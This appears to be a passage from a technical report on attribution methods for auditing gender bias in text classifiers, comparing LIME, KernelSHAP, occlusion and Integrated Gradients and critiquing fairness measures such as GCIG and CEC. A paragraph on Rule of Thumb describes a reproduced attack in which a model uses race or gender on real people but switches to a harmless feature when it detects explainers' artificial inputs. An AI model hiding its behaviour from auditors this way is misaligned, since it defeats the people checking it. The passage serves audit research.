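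πₖ = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, controls how quickly the weights fall as more words disappear.

Suppose first that all four versions of the toy sentence have equal weight. The logit averages 2 when "she" is visible and 1 when it is masked, so the coefficient of "she" is 1.0. For "furious" the averages are 2.75 and 0.25, so its coefficient is 2.5. The intercept is −0.25. These coefficients match the Shapley values, but the formula predicts 3.25 for the full sentence instead of 3.5. Its predictions are off by 0.25 for every version because no linear formula can reproduce an interaction.

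With its default weights, LIME divides the score differently. For a two-word sentence, the full sentence has a weight of 1, each version with one word masked has about 0.50, and the fully masked version has only 0.0003. The fully masked version therefore has almost no effect on the fit, which matches the other three almost exactly with coefficients of 1.5 and 3.0 and an intercept of −1.0.

| Method | she | furious | Intercept | Prediction for full sentence |
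|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Occlusion | 1.5 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Shapley values | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| Linear fit, LIME's default weights | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 |

In every row, each word gets what it adds alone, so the methods differ only in how they assign the interaction. Occlusion gives each word the full point from the interaction, Shapley values give each word half a point, and the linear fits can do either, depending on the weights. In practice, LIME also samples some versions of the text more often than others, which further changes how the interaction is assigned.

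The choice of bandwidth also matters in longer texts. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. A researcher who reports that "she" pushed a classifier towards "toxic" should therefore check that the sign stays the same when the bandwidth changes.

The program reports R², a measure of how well the linear formula fits the classifier's outputs. A high R² doesn't rule out an interaction between words. In the toy example with equal weights, R² is 0.97 even though the formula has no term for "she" and "furious" together.

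### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP combines LIME's linear fit with Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every possible copy, has no penalty and gives a copy with m of its n words visible the weight

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, m) · m · (n − m) ]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m words out of n. The weight is infinite when m is 0 or n, so the formula must match the classifier exactly on the fully masked text and on the full text. For the toy sentence, the intercept must be 0 and the coefficients must add up to 3.5. The two versions with one visible word have logits of 0.5 and 2, which are one point short of that total. The best fit raises both by half a point, to 1.0 and 2.5.

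For a text of ten distinct words, the two methods weight each copy as follows:

| Words removed | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to copies that have lost only one word or kept only one, because these show most directly what a single word adds. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) explains that, instead of weighting the copies, a program can draw them with probabilities proportional to these weights.

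shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for a software library, applies KernelSHAP to "I really loved this amazing film" and a classifier that resembles BERT. Six words have 64 possible masked versions, and the program had a budget of 50 model calls. It gave 0.156 to "amazing", 0.147 to "loved" and 0.137 to "really", with much smaller scores for the other three words. All six add up to 0.472, the sentiment score of the full sentence when the fully masked one counts as 0. The scores were estimates, but the fit forces even estimates to have the right total, so a correct total is no evidence that the score of an individual word is accurate.

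### Model calls and random variation

The methods differ enormously in how often they run the classifier. The figures below count one call per masked copy.

| Method | Calls for n words | Calls for 20 words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occlusion | n + 1 | 21 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |
| KernelSHAP, default setting | 2n + 2,048 | 2,088 |
| LIME, default setting | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Neither occlusion with a mask token nor the exact calculation of Shapley values involves randomness. kernelshap, an R package, calculates exact values by default for up to eight features, which would cover many template sentences and requires at most 256 masked versions. For longer texts, programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of either masked copies or orders in which words are added. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the weighted fit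 to masked copies gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over sampled orders when the model was not close to linear.

LIME's scores and sampled Shapley values vary from run to run because they depend on randomly drawn masked copies of the text. More copies reduce the variation, but long texts need many more of them. The number that Mardaoui and Garreau proved sufficient grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so their guarantee is of little practical use for a long comment. Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable but not more accurate. In a gender-swapped pair, some of the difference in attribution may come from the random draw. Using the same masks for both sentences and repeating the calculation with several seeds would help separate this noise from an effect of gender.

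Default settings can greatly affect the score of a gendered word. According to the LIME documentation, the program by default removes all occurrences of a word together, so three instances of "she" in a text get one score. It also reports at most ten words. The SHAP documentation describes a similar limit for KernelSHAP, which has selected ten features for the fit by default since version 0.47. In a long comment, a pronoun with a small effect may get no score, or a score of 0, because ten other words had larger effects.

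Programs also differ in the output they explain. The standard LIME program uses probabilities, whereas the Interpreto library uses logits by default and draws only 100 copies. In the toy example, occlusion scores "furious" twice as high as "she" in logits but nearly four times as high in probabilities (0.35 against 0.09).

### What a masked sentence is to the model

The toy formula defines an output for every combination of visible words. A real classifier also returns a number for "[mask] was [mask]", but its training for classification may not have included any such input. Although BERT's earlier training included masks, the labelled reviews or comments used for fine-tuning normally contain none. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

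*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates a problem with masking, using a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Occlusion scores a word by comparing the model's output for that word with its output for a mask token. The dictionary contains no mask token, so the model had no chance to learn a sensible output for it. That output depends largely on the model's random initial weights and other training settings. Two classifiers trained on the same data could therefore give the same output for every real word but assign those words different occlusion scores.

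It is less clear that this makes the scores wrong. Hase and colleagues accept that the change in output is a real fact about the trained model, since removing the word did change the output. They object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and a score that depends on the random seed partly reflects something else. So in a study of gender bias, a high score for "she" could come from the model's arbitrary response to the mask that replaced it.

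As a remedy, they propose training the classifier on masked texts as well. For every training text, they added a copy that kept the label but only 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) likewise recommends models that support masking, partly because occlusion then no longer relies on unfamiliar inputs. Developers can use this approach when building a new classifier, but it is less useful for auditing an existing one, because retraining produces a different model, which may treat gendered words differently.

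### Deleting, masking and resampling

Deleting a word needs no special token and works with any classifier, but it shifts later words to new positions and can leave a fragment such as "was furious". LIME deletes words by default. If the user asks for a separate score for each position, LIME replaces the word with the made-up string "UNKWORDZ", which BERT would split into several meaningless pieces.

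Replacing a word with a mask token keeps every other word in its place. A program can also leave the text unchanged and block attention to the word, so that no other token's embedding takes in information from it. Or it can set the word's embedding to zero. *What You Read is What You Classify* points out that this is equivalent to using a mask token whose embedding is all zeros, and that it requires no addition to the vocabulary.

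Resampling fills the gap with words sampled from a language model's predictions for that position and averages the classifier's output over them. The resulting sentences look like ordinary text, which seems to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the method can understate the effect of gendered words because some replacements restore the original word. Suppose the language model completes "___ was furious" with "she" half the time and "he" the other half. The toy logit then averages 2.75, so "she" scores 0.75 instead of 1.5. In "___ hurt herself", the language model would nearly always predict "she", so the word's score would be close to 0 even if it strongly affected the classifier's output.

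Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values has the same property, because it averages over replacements that fit the visible words. Their practical approximations, though, treat the features as independent and draw replacements without regard to the rest of the text. These replacements don't always restore "she", but they can produce "He hurt herself".

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, one of them SST-2, and then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random. They treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the models. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. It was up to 10.5 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens for BERT on SST-2, and up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention for RoBERTa.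 Resampling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This may not be due to unfamiliarity, since a fluent replacement can change the meaning of a review and make the original label wrong.

The choice between masking words and resampling them may matter less for broad conclusions than for individual scores. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) repeated an experiment on hate speech detection with mask tokens in place of resampled words. The values changed but the overall trends did not, and masking was faster. With resampling, however, a researcher can read the altered sentences and judge whether they make sense. Comparing the scores for "she" and "he" depends on individual values, so similar trends are only limited evidence that both methods would give the same result.

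### Models reached only through an interface

Many companies let users send texts to a language model and receive its answers without access to the model's weights. Removal-based methods still work in principle, but each call to the model costs money. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the default number of calls per text as 500 for SHAP's routine for language models and 5,000 for LIME. At those rates, a study of 1,000 gender-swapped pairs would need one million calls with SHAP and ten million with LIME.

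Occlusion also misses small effects when the interface returns only a label. Masking either "she" or "furious" leaves the toy classifier's label unchanged, so occlusion based on labels alone would give both words a score of 0.

Rule of Thumb, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose, needs no new calls. It takes a collection of texts for which the answers are already available and learns to predict the answers from incomplete information:

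C(x) ≈ σ( G + Σⱼ fⱼ ), with j running over a random selection of tokens

C(x) is the recorded answer for text x, σ is the sigmoid function, G is a constant and fⱼ is the score of token j. A separate model such as BERT produces an embedding for each token, and a single linear formula, fitted once to the whole collection, converts each embedding into a score. The program drops tokens at random during fitting so that the scores remain useful when only part of a text is known.

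Rawal and colleagues tried this on a résumé filter that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano to pick out candidates for an information technology job from a collection that also included teachers, accountants and chefs. Words related to computing generally had positive scores, and words from other professions had negative ones. The researchers also gave Rule of Thumb each candidate's race, gender and political orientation as extra features. LIME and SHAP can't score these features because the filter received only the résumé summary as input. All three features had negligible scores, in line with an earlier study that found GPT-3 largely unbiased in a similar task.

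These scores measure how well a feature predicts the filter's answer, not how changing the feature would affect that answer. If most of the teachers in a collection were women and most of the computing specialists were men, gender would help predict rejection even if the filter ignored it. In the résumé experiment, Rawal and colleagues varied the names and political orientations on otherwise unchanged résumés, which should have prevented this kind of link. The negligible score for gender is therefore reasonable evidence that its average effect is small, but gender could still have effects in opposite directions that cancel out across the collection.

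Auditors without access to a model often train a second model to mimic its answers and then apply LIME or SHAP to the mimic. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings with five mimics whose accuracy ranged from 69 to 72 per cent. All five gave the highest importance to whether the product was an Amazon brand, but they disagreed about which features came next. A company could therefore blame an unwelcome finding on the choice of mimic. Rule of Thumb does not explain a mimic's reactions to artificial inputs, but it also fits a model to the answers, and a different formula or set of embeddings could change its scores.

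Rule of Thumb has a clearer advantage when a model is built to hide its bias. Rawal and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a model bases its decisions about real people on race or gender but switches to a harmless feature when it detects the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. They ran ten experiments, using tables of personal data rather than texts. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89 per cent of cases in every experiment, while LIME and SHAP did so in at most 5 per cent of cases in all but one.

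## How the two sets of scores are compared and summarised

To compare a gender-swapped pair, a researcher subtracts the swapped copy's attribution scores from the original's, position by position. For the toy classifier, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a fully masked baseline input both give these scores:

| | she / he | was | furious | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| She was furious | 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
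| He was furious | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attribution difference | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The word "furious" accounts for a third of the total difference between the two sets of scores, even though only the pronoun changed. The two sets must be comparable before anyone can interpret this result.

### Lining up the scores

Both sets of scores must explain the same class. A program that explains the predicted class will explain different classes for the two inputs if the swap changes the prediction. The toy classifier's logit for "positive" is its logit for "negative" with the sign reversed. If a program explained "negative" for the first sentence and "positive" for the second, "furious" would score 2.5 and −2, an apparent difference of 4.5.

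Some methods rank a text's tokens in nearly the same order whichever class they explain. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares each method's token rankings across classes. The average rank correlation was close to 1 for raw attention weights and attention rollout. For several other methods it was below 0.05, as one would expect if different words support different classes.

The output scale matters just as much. If the toy scores are computed for probabilities instead of logits, the attribution differences are 0.106 for the pronoun and −0.016 for "furious", so the difference for "furious" changes sign. The word adds more beside "she" than beside "he" in logits, but slightly less in probabilities, because "she" has already moved the output towards the flat end of the sigmoid.

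Normalising the scores can also reverse the sign of a difference. If a researcher divides each score by the total for its sentence, the share of "furious" is 0.71 in "She was furious" and 1 in "He was furious". The difference is −0.29, even though the raw score for "furious" is higher in the first sentence. Wang and colleagues tried normalised scores but got their best results with raw ones.

Finally, the token positions in the two texts have to match. Inseq, a software library for computing attribution scores, stops with an error if the texts have different numbers of tokens. Inseq's *Comparing Attributions with PairAggregator* gives a French example in which the masculine "gérant" (manager) is one token but the feminine "gérante" is two, so the user has to merge the two tokens before subtracting the scores.

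By default, Inseq merges the scores of a word's pieces by keeping the one with the largest absolute value, so scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7. Adding them would give −0.3 and preserve completeness, which the default does not. Inseq also subtracts the first text's scores from the second's by default, so a researcher who enters the original first gets swapped minus original, which reverses the sign of every difference.

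### What each summary keeps and loses

A text of 50 tokens has 50 attribution differences, so researchers need a summary. Sensitive-token reliance is the simplest, and it doesn't even require the swapped copy. Wang and colleagues define it as

reliance(x, c) = aⱼ*ᶜ, where j* is the gendered token with the largest |aⱼᶜ|

The score keeps its sign, and for "She was furious" it is 1.0. Wang and colleagues use it to predict how much a swap will change the output, and they found that the sum or average of the gendered tokens' scores worked about as well. The choice can still matter for an individual text. If three gendered words score 0.4, 0.4 and −0.5, the reliance is −0.5, although together the words raised the output by 0.3. The measure also ignores words that aren't gendered, such as "furious".

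A researcher can instead average the signed scores of each gendered word over a corpus to see whether "she" typically pushes the prediction towards "negative". As with average score gaps, effects in opposite directions cancel. Counting the scores above a threshold avoids this but discards the size of each effect. In the toy pair, only the pronoun counts as changed at a threshold of 0.75, while "furious" also counts at 0.4.

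Distances use all the attribution differences dᵢ:

L1 = Σ |dᵢ|

L2 = √(Σ dᵢ²)

L2 gives more weight to a few large differences, while L1 treats one difference of 1.0 and ten of 0.1 alike. Small errors in the scores add up in L1, so it tends to grow with the length of the text. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe Explanation Difference (EDiff), which Germino and colleagues introduced in 2025. EDiff is the average L1 distance between the scores for a person's data and the scores for the same data with only the protected attribute, such as gender, flipped.

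Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two sets of scores, treated as vectors:

cos θ = Σ aᵢãᵢ / (‖a‖ · ‖ã‖)

Here a stands for the original's scores, ã for the swapped copy's, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. If every score in the sentence about a woman is double its counterpart, the cosine is 1, its highest value. A classifier could therefore rate women's anger as twice as negative as men's without the cosine showing any difference.

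Normalised variance across groups has the same limitation. It scales each set of scores to length 1, takes the variance between the groups at each position, adds up the variances and takes the square root. With two groups, the result is half the L2 distance between the scaled vectors, which equals √((1 − cos θ)/2). It therefore contains the same information as the cosine, but runs from 0 for vectors in the same direction to 1 for vectors in opposite directions.

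Rank correlation compares the order of the tokens. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of tokens that both sets of scores rank in the same order, subtracts the number ranked in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Suppose four tokens score 2.00, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00 in one sentence and 2.00, 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02 in the other. The scores have hardly changed, but τ is 0 because the three unimportant tokens are in reverse order. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is above 0.999.

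*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) says that Kendall's τ is often misleading, partly because of such noise among low-scoring words. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson's correlation instead. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also argues against using rank correlation by default to judge attention-based scores, and includes example texts for which the average τ between methods was only 0.01 and 0.05. However, Pearson's correlation, like Kendall's τ, remains 1 if every score doubles, which is a weakness when comparing gender-swapped inputs.

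Top-k overlap looks only at the k highest-ranked tokens. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives the formula:

overlap = |top(E₁, k) ∩ top(E₂, k)| / k

E₁ and E₂ are the two sets of scores. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) adds stricter versions that also require the shared tokens to have the same rank, the same sign or both. Researchers devised these measures to compare two explanations of a single prediction. For a gender-swapped pair, the program has to count "she" and "he" as the same token, or the swap itself will lower the overlap. For short template sentences, k also has to be chosen carefully, because the top five tokens of a five-token sentence always overlap completely.

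A second toy classifier illustrates how these summaries differ. Its logit is 2·furious + 1.5·she, with no interaction. It gives the two sentences the same outputs as the original toy classifier, 3.5 and 2, but its attributions for the two sentences differ only at the pronoun.

| Summary | With interaction | Without interaction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score gap | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sensitive-token reliance, "she" | 1.0 | 1.5 |
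| L1 distance | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| L2 distance | 1.12 | 1.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's τ, adjusted for ties | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised variance (square root) | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Three of the measures of distance or agreement don't distinguish between the classifiers. The other three, L2, cosine and normalised variance, indicate a larger change for the classifier without the interaction, even though it gives "furious" exactly the same weight for women and men. A researcher looking for words that a classifier weights differently beside "she" would do better to examine the attribution differences on the unchanged words directly.

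### Testing many pairs

For a corpus of N pairs, a paired test asks whether the average of a signed summary differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The usual statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √N)

where d̄ is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing helps because the score of "furious" may vary far more from one sentence to the next than between the two versions of one sentence. Subtracting within each pair removes the variation between sentences.

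The t statistic grows with the number of pairs, but the effect size d̄/s doesn't. If the average difference is 0.02 logits and the standard deviation is 0.4, the effect size is 0.05. With 100 pairs, t is 0.5, which is far from significant, while with 10,000 pairs the same effect size gives a highly significant t of 5. When the sentences come from templates, the number of pairs also overstates the number of independent observations, since a thousand pairs may come from only eleven templates.

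The same test doesn't work for distances such as L1, which are never negative. The average L1 distance is above zero whenever the scores differ at all, even if only because of random sampling in LIME or KernelSHAP. It needs to be compared with the distances produced by other edits, such as the paraphrases of similar size in *Compared to What?* (2026).

Testing several words or measures at once raises the risk of a false positive. *Compared to What?* tests twelve hypotheses for each combination of metric, baseline and model. Without correction, twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive.

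Trying several attribution methods creates the same problem. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard used data about reoffending to test whether scores were less stable for one group than for another. They found no significant difference with SHAP alone (p = 0.96) but a clear one after averaging SHAP and LIME scores (p = 0.002). They conclude that a single method can miss a disparity. That is possible, but the result also shows how much a finding can depend on the method, so researchers should choose their method before they see the results.

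Some studies have no exact pairs and compare whole groups. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, match similar people from two groups and compare the groups' attribution vectors using the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(e, e′)] + E[k(f, f′)] − 2·E[k(e, f)]

The vectors e and e′ come from one group, f and f′ come from the other, and k measures the similarity of two vectors. The result is zero if vectors are as similar across the groups as within them. To get a p-value, a program shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels give a value at least as large as the original. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) later turned the measure into a training objective.

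A group comparison can miss differences that a paired one would find. Suppose two words score 1 and 2 in the female version and 2 and 1 in the male version for half the pairs, and the reverse for the other half. Every pair differs, but both groups contain the same mixture of vectors, so the discrepancy is zero.

### The differences add up to the score gap

Let x be the original, x̃ the swapped copy and b a baseline input that both share. If the attribution method satisfies completeness, then

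Σᵢ [aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x̃)] = [F(x) − F(b)] − [F(x̃) − F(b)] = F(x) − F(x̃)

When one set of scores is subtracted from the other, the baseline's output cancels, so the signed sum of the differences equals the gap between the classifier's two outputs. In the toy example, this sum is 1.0 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. A researcher can get the same total by running the classifier on both inputs, so the sum adds no evidence of bias beyond the gap itself. Any new information must lie in how the differences are spread over the words.

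The sum is still useful for checking the calculation. If two sentences each have an Integrated Gradients total of about 3, an error of 5 per cent in each total, the usual tolerance, could change their difference by as much as 0.3, which is larger than many score gaps. Pairs therefore need more integration steps than single sentences do.

The equation fails if the two baseline outputs differ, which can happen when a swapped name splits into more tokens than the original and the fully masked copy therefore contains more mask tokens. The attribution differences then add up to the score gap minus the difference between the baseline outputs. The equation also fails for methods without completeness. For example, occlusion gives differences of 1.5 for the pronoun and 1.0 for "furious", which add up to 2.5, although the score gap is only 1.5.

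Given this result, EDiff computed from exact SHAP values can't be smaller than the average absolute score gap, because the absolute values of a set of numbers always add up to at least the absolute value of their sum. Every model whose output changes when gender flips therefore has a positive EDiff. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard treat any positive value as a sign of procedural unfairness, meaning unfair reasoning, regardless of whether the outcomes are fair. Subtracting the average absolute gap from EDiff would leave only the differences that cancel within a text, so it would miss the interaction in the toy classifier, whose two differences have the same sign.

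An experiment in *Inseq* (2023), the paper that introduced the library, allows a rough comparison between gaps and attribution differences. Turkish has a gender-neutral pronoun, "o", so a translation program has to choose a gender when it translates "O bir ___" ("He/She is a ___") into English. For 49 occupations, the researchers compared the translations with "she" and with "he", and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. The difference in the pronoun's probability, which is the simpler measurement, was more closely related to these percentages, with a correlation of −0.44. None of the attribution differences had a correlation larger than 0.23, and those from Integrated Gradients were not significant. The experiment used L2 norms to get one score per token, which discards signs, so a different way of combining the scores might have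 produced stronger correlations.

### The swapped sentence as baseline input

A researcher can also use the swapped sentence itself as the baseline input. Integrated Gradients then gives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xᵢ dα

For every unchanged word, xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is zero, so its score is zero. By completeness, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x̃). The swapped words therefore receive the whole score gap. In the toy example "furious" stays at 1 along the whole path, and the pronoun's score is

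she: ∫₀¹ (0.5 + 1) dα = 1.5

The differences of 1.0 and 0.5 from the masked baseline and the scores of 1.5 and 0 from the swapped baseline describe the same classifier and the same swap. The scores from the swapped baseline measure how much "she" changes the output compared with "he" when everything else stays the same. If the swap changes a single word, this measurement only repeats the score gap, but if it changes several, as in "She loves her husband", the method divides the gap among them.

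This result applies to the embeddings that enter the model's first layer. If a researcher computes the scores from a later layer, where the vector for "furious" already depends on the pronoun, "furious" can again receive part of the gap.

### Different scores without a score gap

If the interaction coefficient in the original toy classifier changes from +1 to −0.5, the logit becomes

2·furious + 0.5·she − 0.5·she·furious

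"She was furious" now scores 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, the same as "He was furious". The score gap is zero. The Shapley values still differ:

| | she / he | furious |
|---|---:|---:|
| She was furious | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| He was furious | 0 | 2.00 |
| Attribution difference | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The L1 distance is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.99. An auditor might call this hidden bias, with "she" counting as slightly negative and "furious" counting for less when it describes a woman. The two effects happen to cancel in this sentence.

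That description may be right. If the formula applies to real text, the classifier also gives "She was here" a logit of 0.5 and "He was here" a logit of 0. In that case, it has a gender bias that the pair with "furious" happens not to show, and the attribution scores are useful as a warning about other sentences.

But the same scores can come from a classifier with no gender bias on any real text. Suppose a second classifier adds 0.5 for "she" only when a mask token stands next to "was". For ordinary sentences its logit is simply 2·furious, whatever the pronoun. Its outputs for the four masked versions are the same as before:

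| Input | Logit |
|---|---:|
| [mask] was [mask] | 0 |
| She was [mask] | 0.5 |
| [mask] was furious | 2 |
| She was furious | 2 |

Shapley values depend only on these outputs, so they are again 0.25 and 1.75. In this classifier, the difference comes from masked inputs that no user would send. Such behaviour is plausible, since Hase and colleagues pointed out that a fine-tuned model's response to mask tokens can depend on its random initial weights.

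Further gender swaps can distinguish the two classifiers even though the attribution scores can't. Changing "She was here" to "He was here" changes the first classifier's output score but not the second's. When attribution scores differ between swapped inputs but output scores don't, it therefore makes sense to treat the difference as a hypothesis and look for real sentences in which the supposed bias changes the output.

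### Two measures of consistent reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard proposed two methods that treat differing attribution scores as unfair in themselves, even when a model's decisions are fair. They start from procedural fairness, the idea that a decision-maker should apply the same standards to everyone. A lender that judges men by credit scores and women by employment history treats them unequally even if it approves equal shares of both.

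The first method, Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG), comes from Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*. It computes a person's scores twice, using a different baseline input each time. Each baseline is the average person in group g with the same true label y:

b(y, g) = average of x over people with label y in group g

IG⁽ᵍ⁾(x) = IG(x; b(y, g))

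The disparity for that person is the normalised variance of these two sets of scores across groups. During training, the program adds the average disparity and a penalty for unequal error rates to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. It computes the scores for the logits to avoid the flat parts of the sigmoid.

Like the second method, GCIG has so far been a method for tables of personal data, not for text. Popoola and Sheppard tested it on four such datasets:

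| Dataset | What the model predicts | Disparity, accuracy only | Disparity, with GCIG |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| German Credit | Creditworthiness | 0.190 | 0.066 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 0.193 | 0.034 |
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 | 0.191 | 0.054 |
| Bank Marketing | Taking up a deposit account | 0.169 | 0.057 |

Accuracy, measured by the F1 score, hardly changed. Over 140 training runs, the gap in error rates between groups explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the disparity. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that fair outcomes don't guarantee consistent explanations. The fall in disparity is less surprising, because the training minimised the same quantity that the test measured. The absolute disparity values also vary between experiments. In a separate test on COMPAS, a model trained for accuracy alone had a disparity of 0.030, lower than GCIG's 0.034 in the main comparison.

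Popoola and Sheppard published the second method, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), in May 2026 in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*. CEC compares two people instead of two baselines. It matches each person with the member of the other group who has the same true label and the most similar financial features, such as income and debt. Popoola and Sheppard prefer real people to data with only the protected attribute flipped, because changing someone's race but not their postcode can produce a combination that is rare in reality.

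Both people's scores must use the same baseline. The paper gives the example of an applicant who earns $60,000 and belongs to a group with an average income of $50,000. The matched applicant earns $62,000 and belongs to a group with an average of $55,000. If each applicant's baseline is their own group's average, their scores for income are proportional to 10 and 7. The second applicant gets the lower score even though they earn more and the model gives income the same weight for both. With $50,000 as the shared baseline, the scores are proportional to 10 and 12, and the difference of 2 reflects the $2,000 difference in income.

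The CEC score is then

CEC(x, x̃) = ½ · ‖ IG(x; b)/‖IG(x; b)‖ − IG(x̃; b)/‖IG(x̃; b)‖ ‖

where x̃ is now the matched person. This is again half the distance between two vectors of length 1, so it depends only on the angle between them. Popoola and Sheppard sort the pairs into four categories, according to whether the predictions agree and whether the explanations agree. They call the category with the same prediction but different reasoning "hidden bias", because tests of outcomes alone can't detect it.

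They tested CEC on German Credit, Adult Income, recent US mortgage applications and synthetic data:

| Dataset | CEC score, accuracy only | CEC score, trained with CEC | Hidden bias, accuracy only | Hidden bias, trained with CEC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German Credit | 0.559 | 0.208 | 67.9% | 17.1% |
| Adult Income | 0.478 | 0.083 | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| US mortgages | 0.360 | 0.159 | 50.7% | 1.0% |
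| Synthetic | 0.293 | 0.275 | 38.9% | 30.0% |

The discussion of the mortgage data gives 0.26 instead of 0.159 for the model trained with CEC. On German Credit, three established methods for making outcomes fairer did worse than no intervention, with about 90 per cent of people in the hidden-bias category. The underlying score is continuous, so the percentages depend on the cutoff between "same" and "different" reasoning.

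Popoola and Sheppard also suggest that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fair outcomes. Their evidence is a German Credit model trained only for accuracy and CEC, which had an F1 score of 0.8235 and no gap in error rates. A model that approved every applicant would produce the same figures, because 70 per cent of the people in that dataset have good credit. They report elsewhere that a strong CEC penalty can push a model towards nearly constant predictions. The equal error rates are therefore weak evidence that the model learned to reason fairly.

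### Whether different scores mean different reasoning

The two methods conflict on a basic point. Under the shared-baseline principle, a difference that comes from using two group averages as baselines is spurious, but GCIG measures just such a difference. The applicant with $60,000 would score 10 against one group's average and 5 against the other's, although the person and the model are the same. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard work out the GCIG penalty for a linear model:

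‖ w ⊙ (b(y, 1) − b(y, 0)) ‖²

Each weight in w multiplies the difference between the two groups' averages for the corresponding feature. The penalty is positive whenever the model uses a feature whose average differs between the groups, even if it applies identical weights to everyone. Discouraging reliance on such features may be reasonable, but a positive penalty doesn't show that the model computes its output differently for the two groups.

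CEC removes the problem with the baseline, but it is still affected by differences between the two people. Suppose a lender scores everyone by adding income and savings, in suitable units. One applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 1, and another has an income of 1 and savings of 3. Both get a total of 4. With a zero baseline, their attribution scores are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the CEC score is 0.45, close to the average for the accuracy-only model on Adult Income. This makes the reasoning look different for the two applicants, even though the lender used the same formula for both and reached the same prediction.

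Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that the CEC score can be above zero even for a model that treats all groups identically, but they argue that close matches keep such a model's score low. However, the program matches people only on financial features, so matched people can differ widely in everything else. The synthetic data suggest that such a model's score can be high. Popoola and Sheppard generated the labels from financial features alone, and the accuracy-only model reproduced them almost perfectly, yet 38.9 per cent of people fell into the hidden-bias category. The model could have learned to rely somewhat on features associated with group membership, but differences between the matched people are at least as plausible an explanation.

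Gender-swapped sentences are better suited to this kind of comparison because every word outside the swap is identical. In a classifier that adds up the contributions of words, the unchanged words have attribution differences of zero, given a shared baseline and an exact calculation. A difference of 0.5 on "furious" therefore means that the word's effect on the chosen output scale depends on the pronoun, at least for some of the inputs the method evaluated.

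Even so, the result depends on whether the scores explain logits or probabilities. The toy classifier without an interaction gives "furious" the same score in both sentences when the scores explain logits. When they explain probabilities, the difference on "furious" is −0.11, because the sigmoid makes every word's effect depend on the others. An auditor would conclude from the probability scores that this classifier treats women's anger differently, and from the logit scores that it doesn't.

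There is also more than one way to describe an interaction. The original toy classifier can be described equally well as a single formula for everyone or as two rules, with "furious" worth 3 points beside "she" and 2 beside "he". Both descriptions give the same output for every sentence, so attribution scores can't distinguish between them. The practical concern is that the classifier rates an angry woman as more negative than an angry man, which the score gap already shows.

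Matching scores also do not prove that the reasoning is the same. Popoola and Sheppard argue in their survey that no method limited to observing a model's inputs and outputs can certify fair reasoning, because a biased model can appear unbiased on artificial inputs, as in the attack that Rawal and colleagues reproduced.

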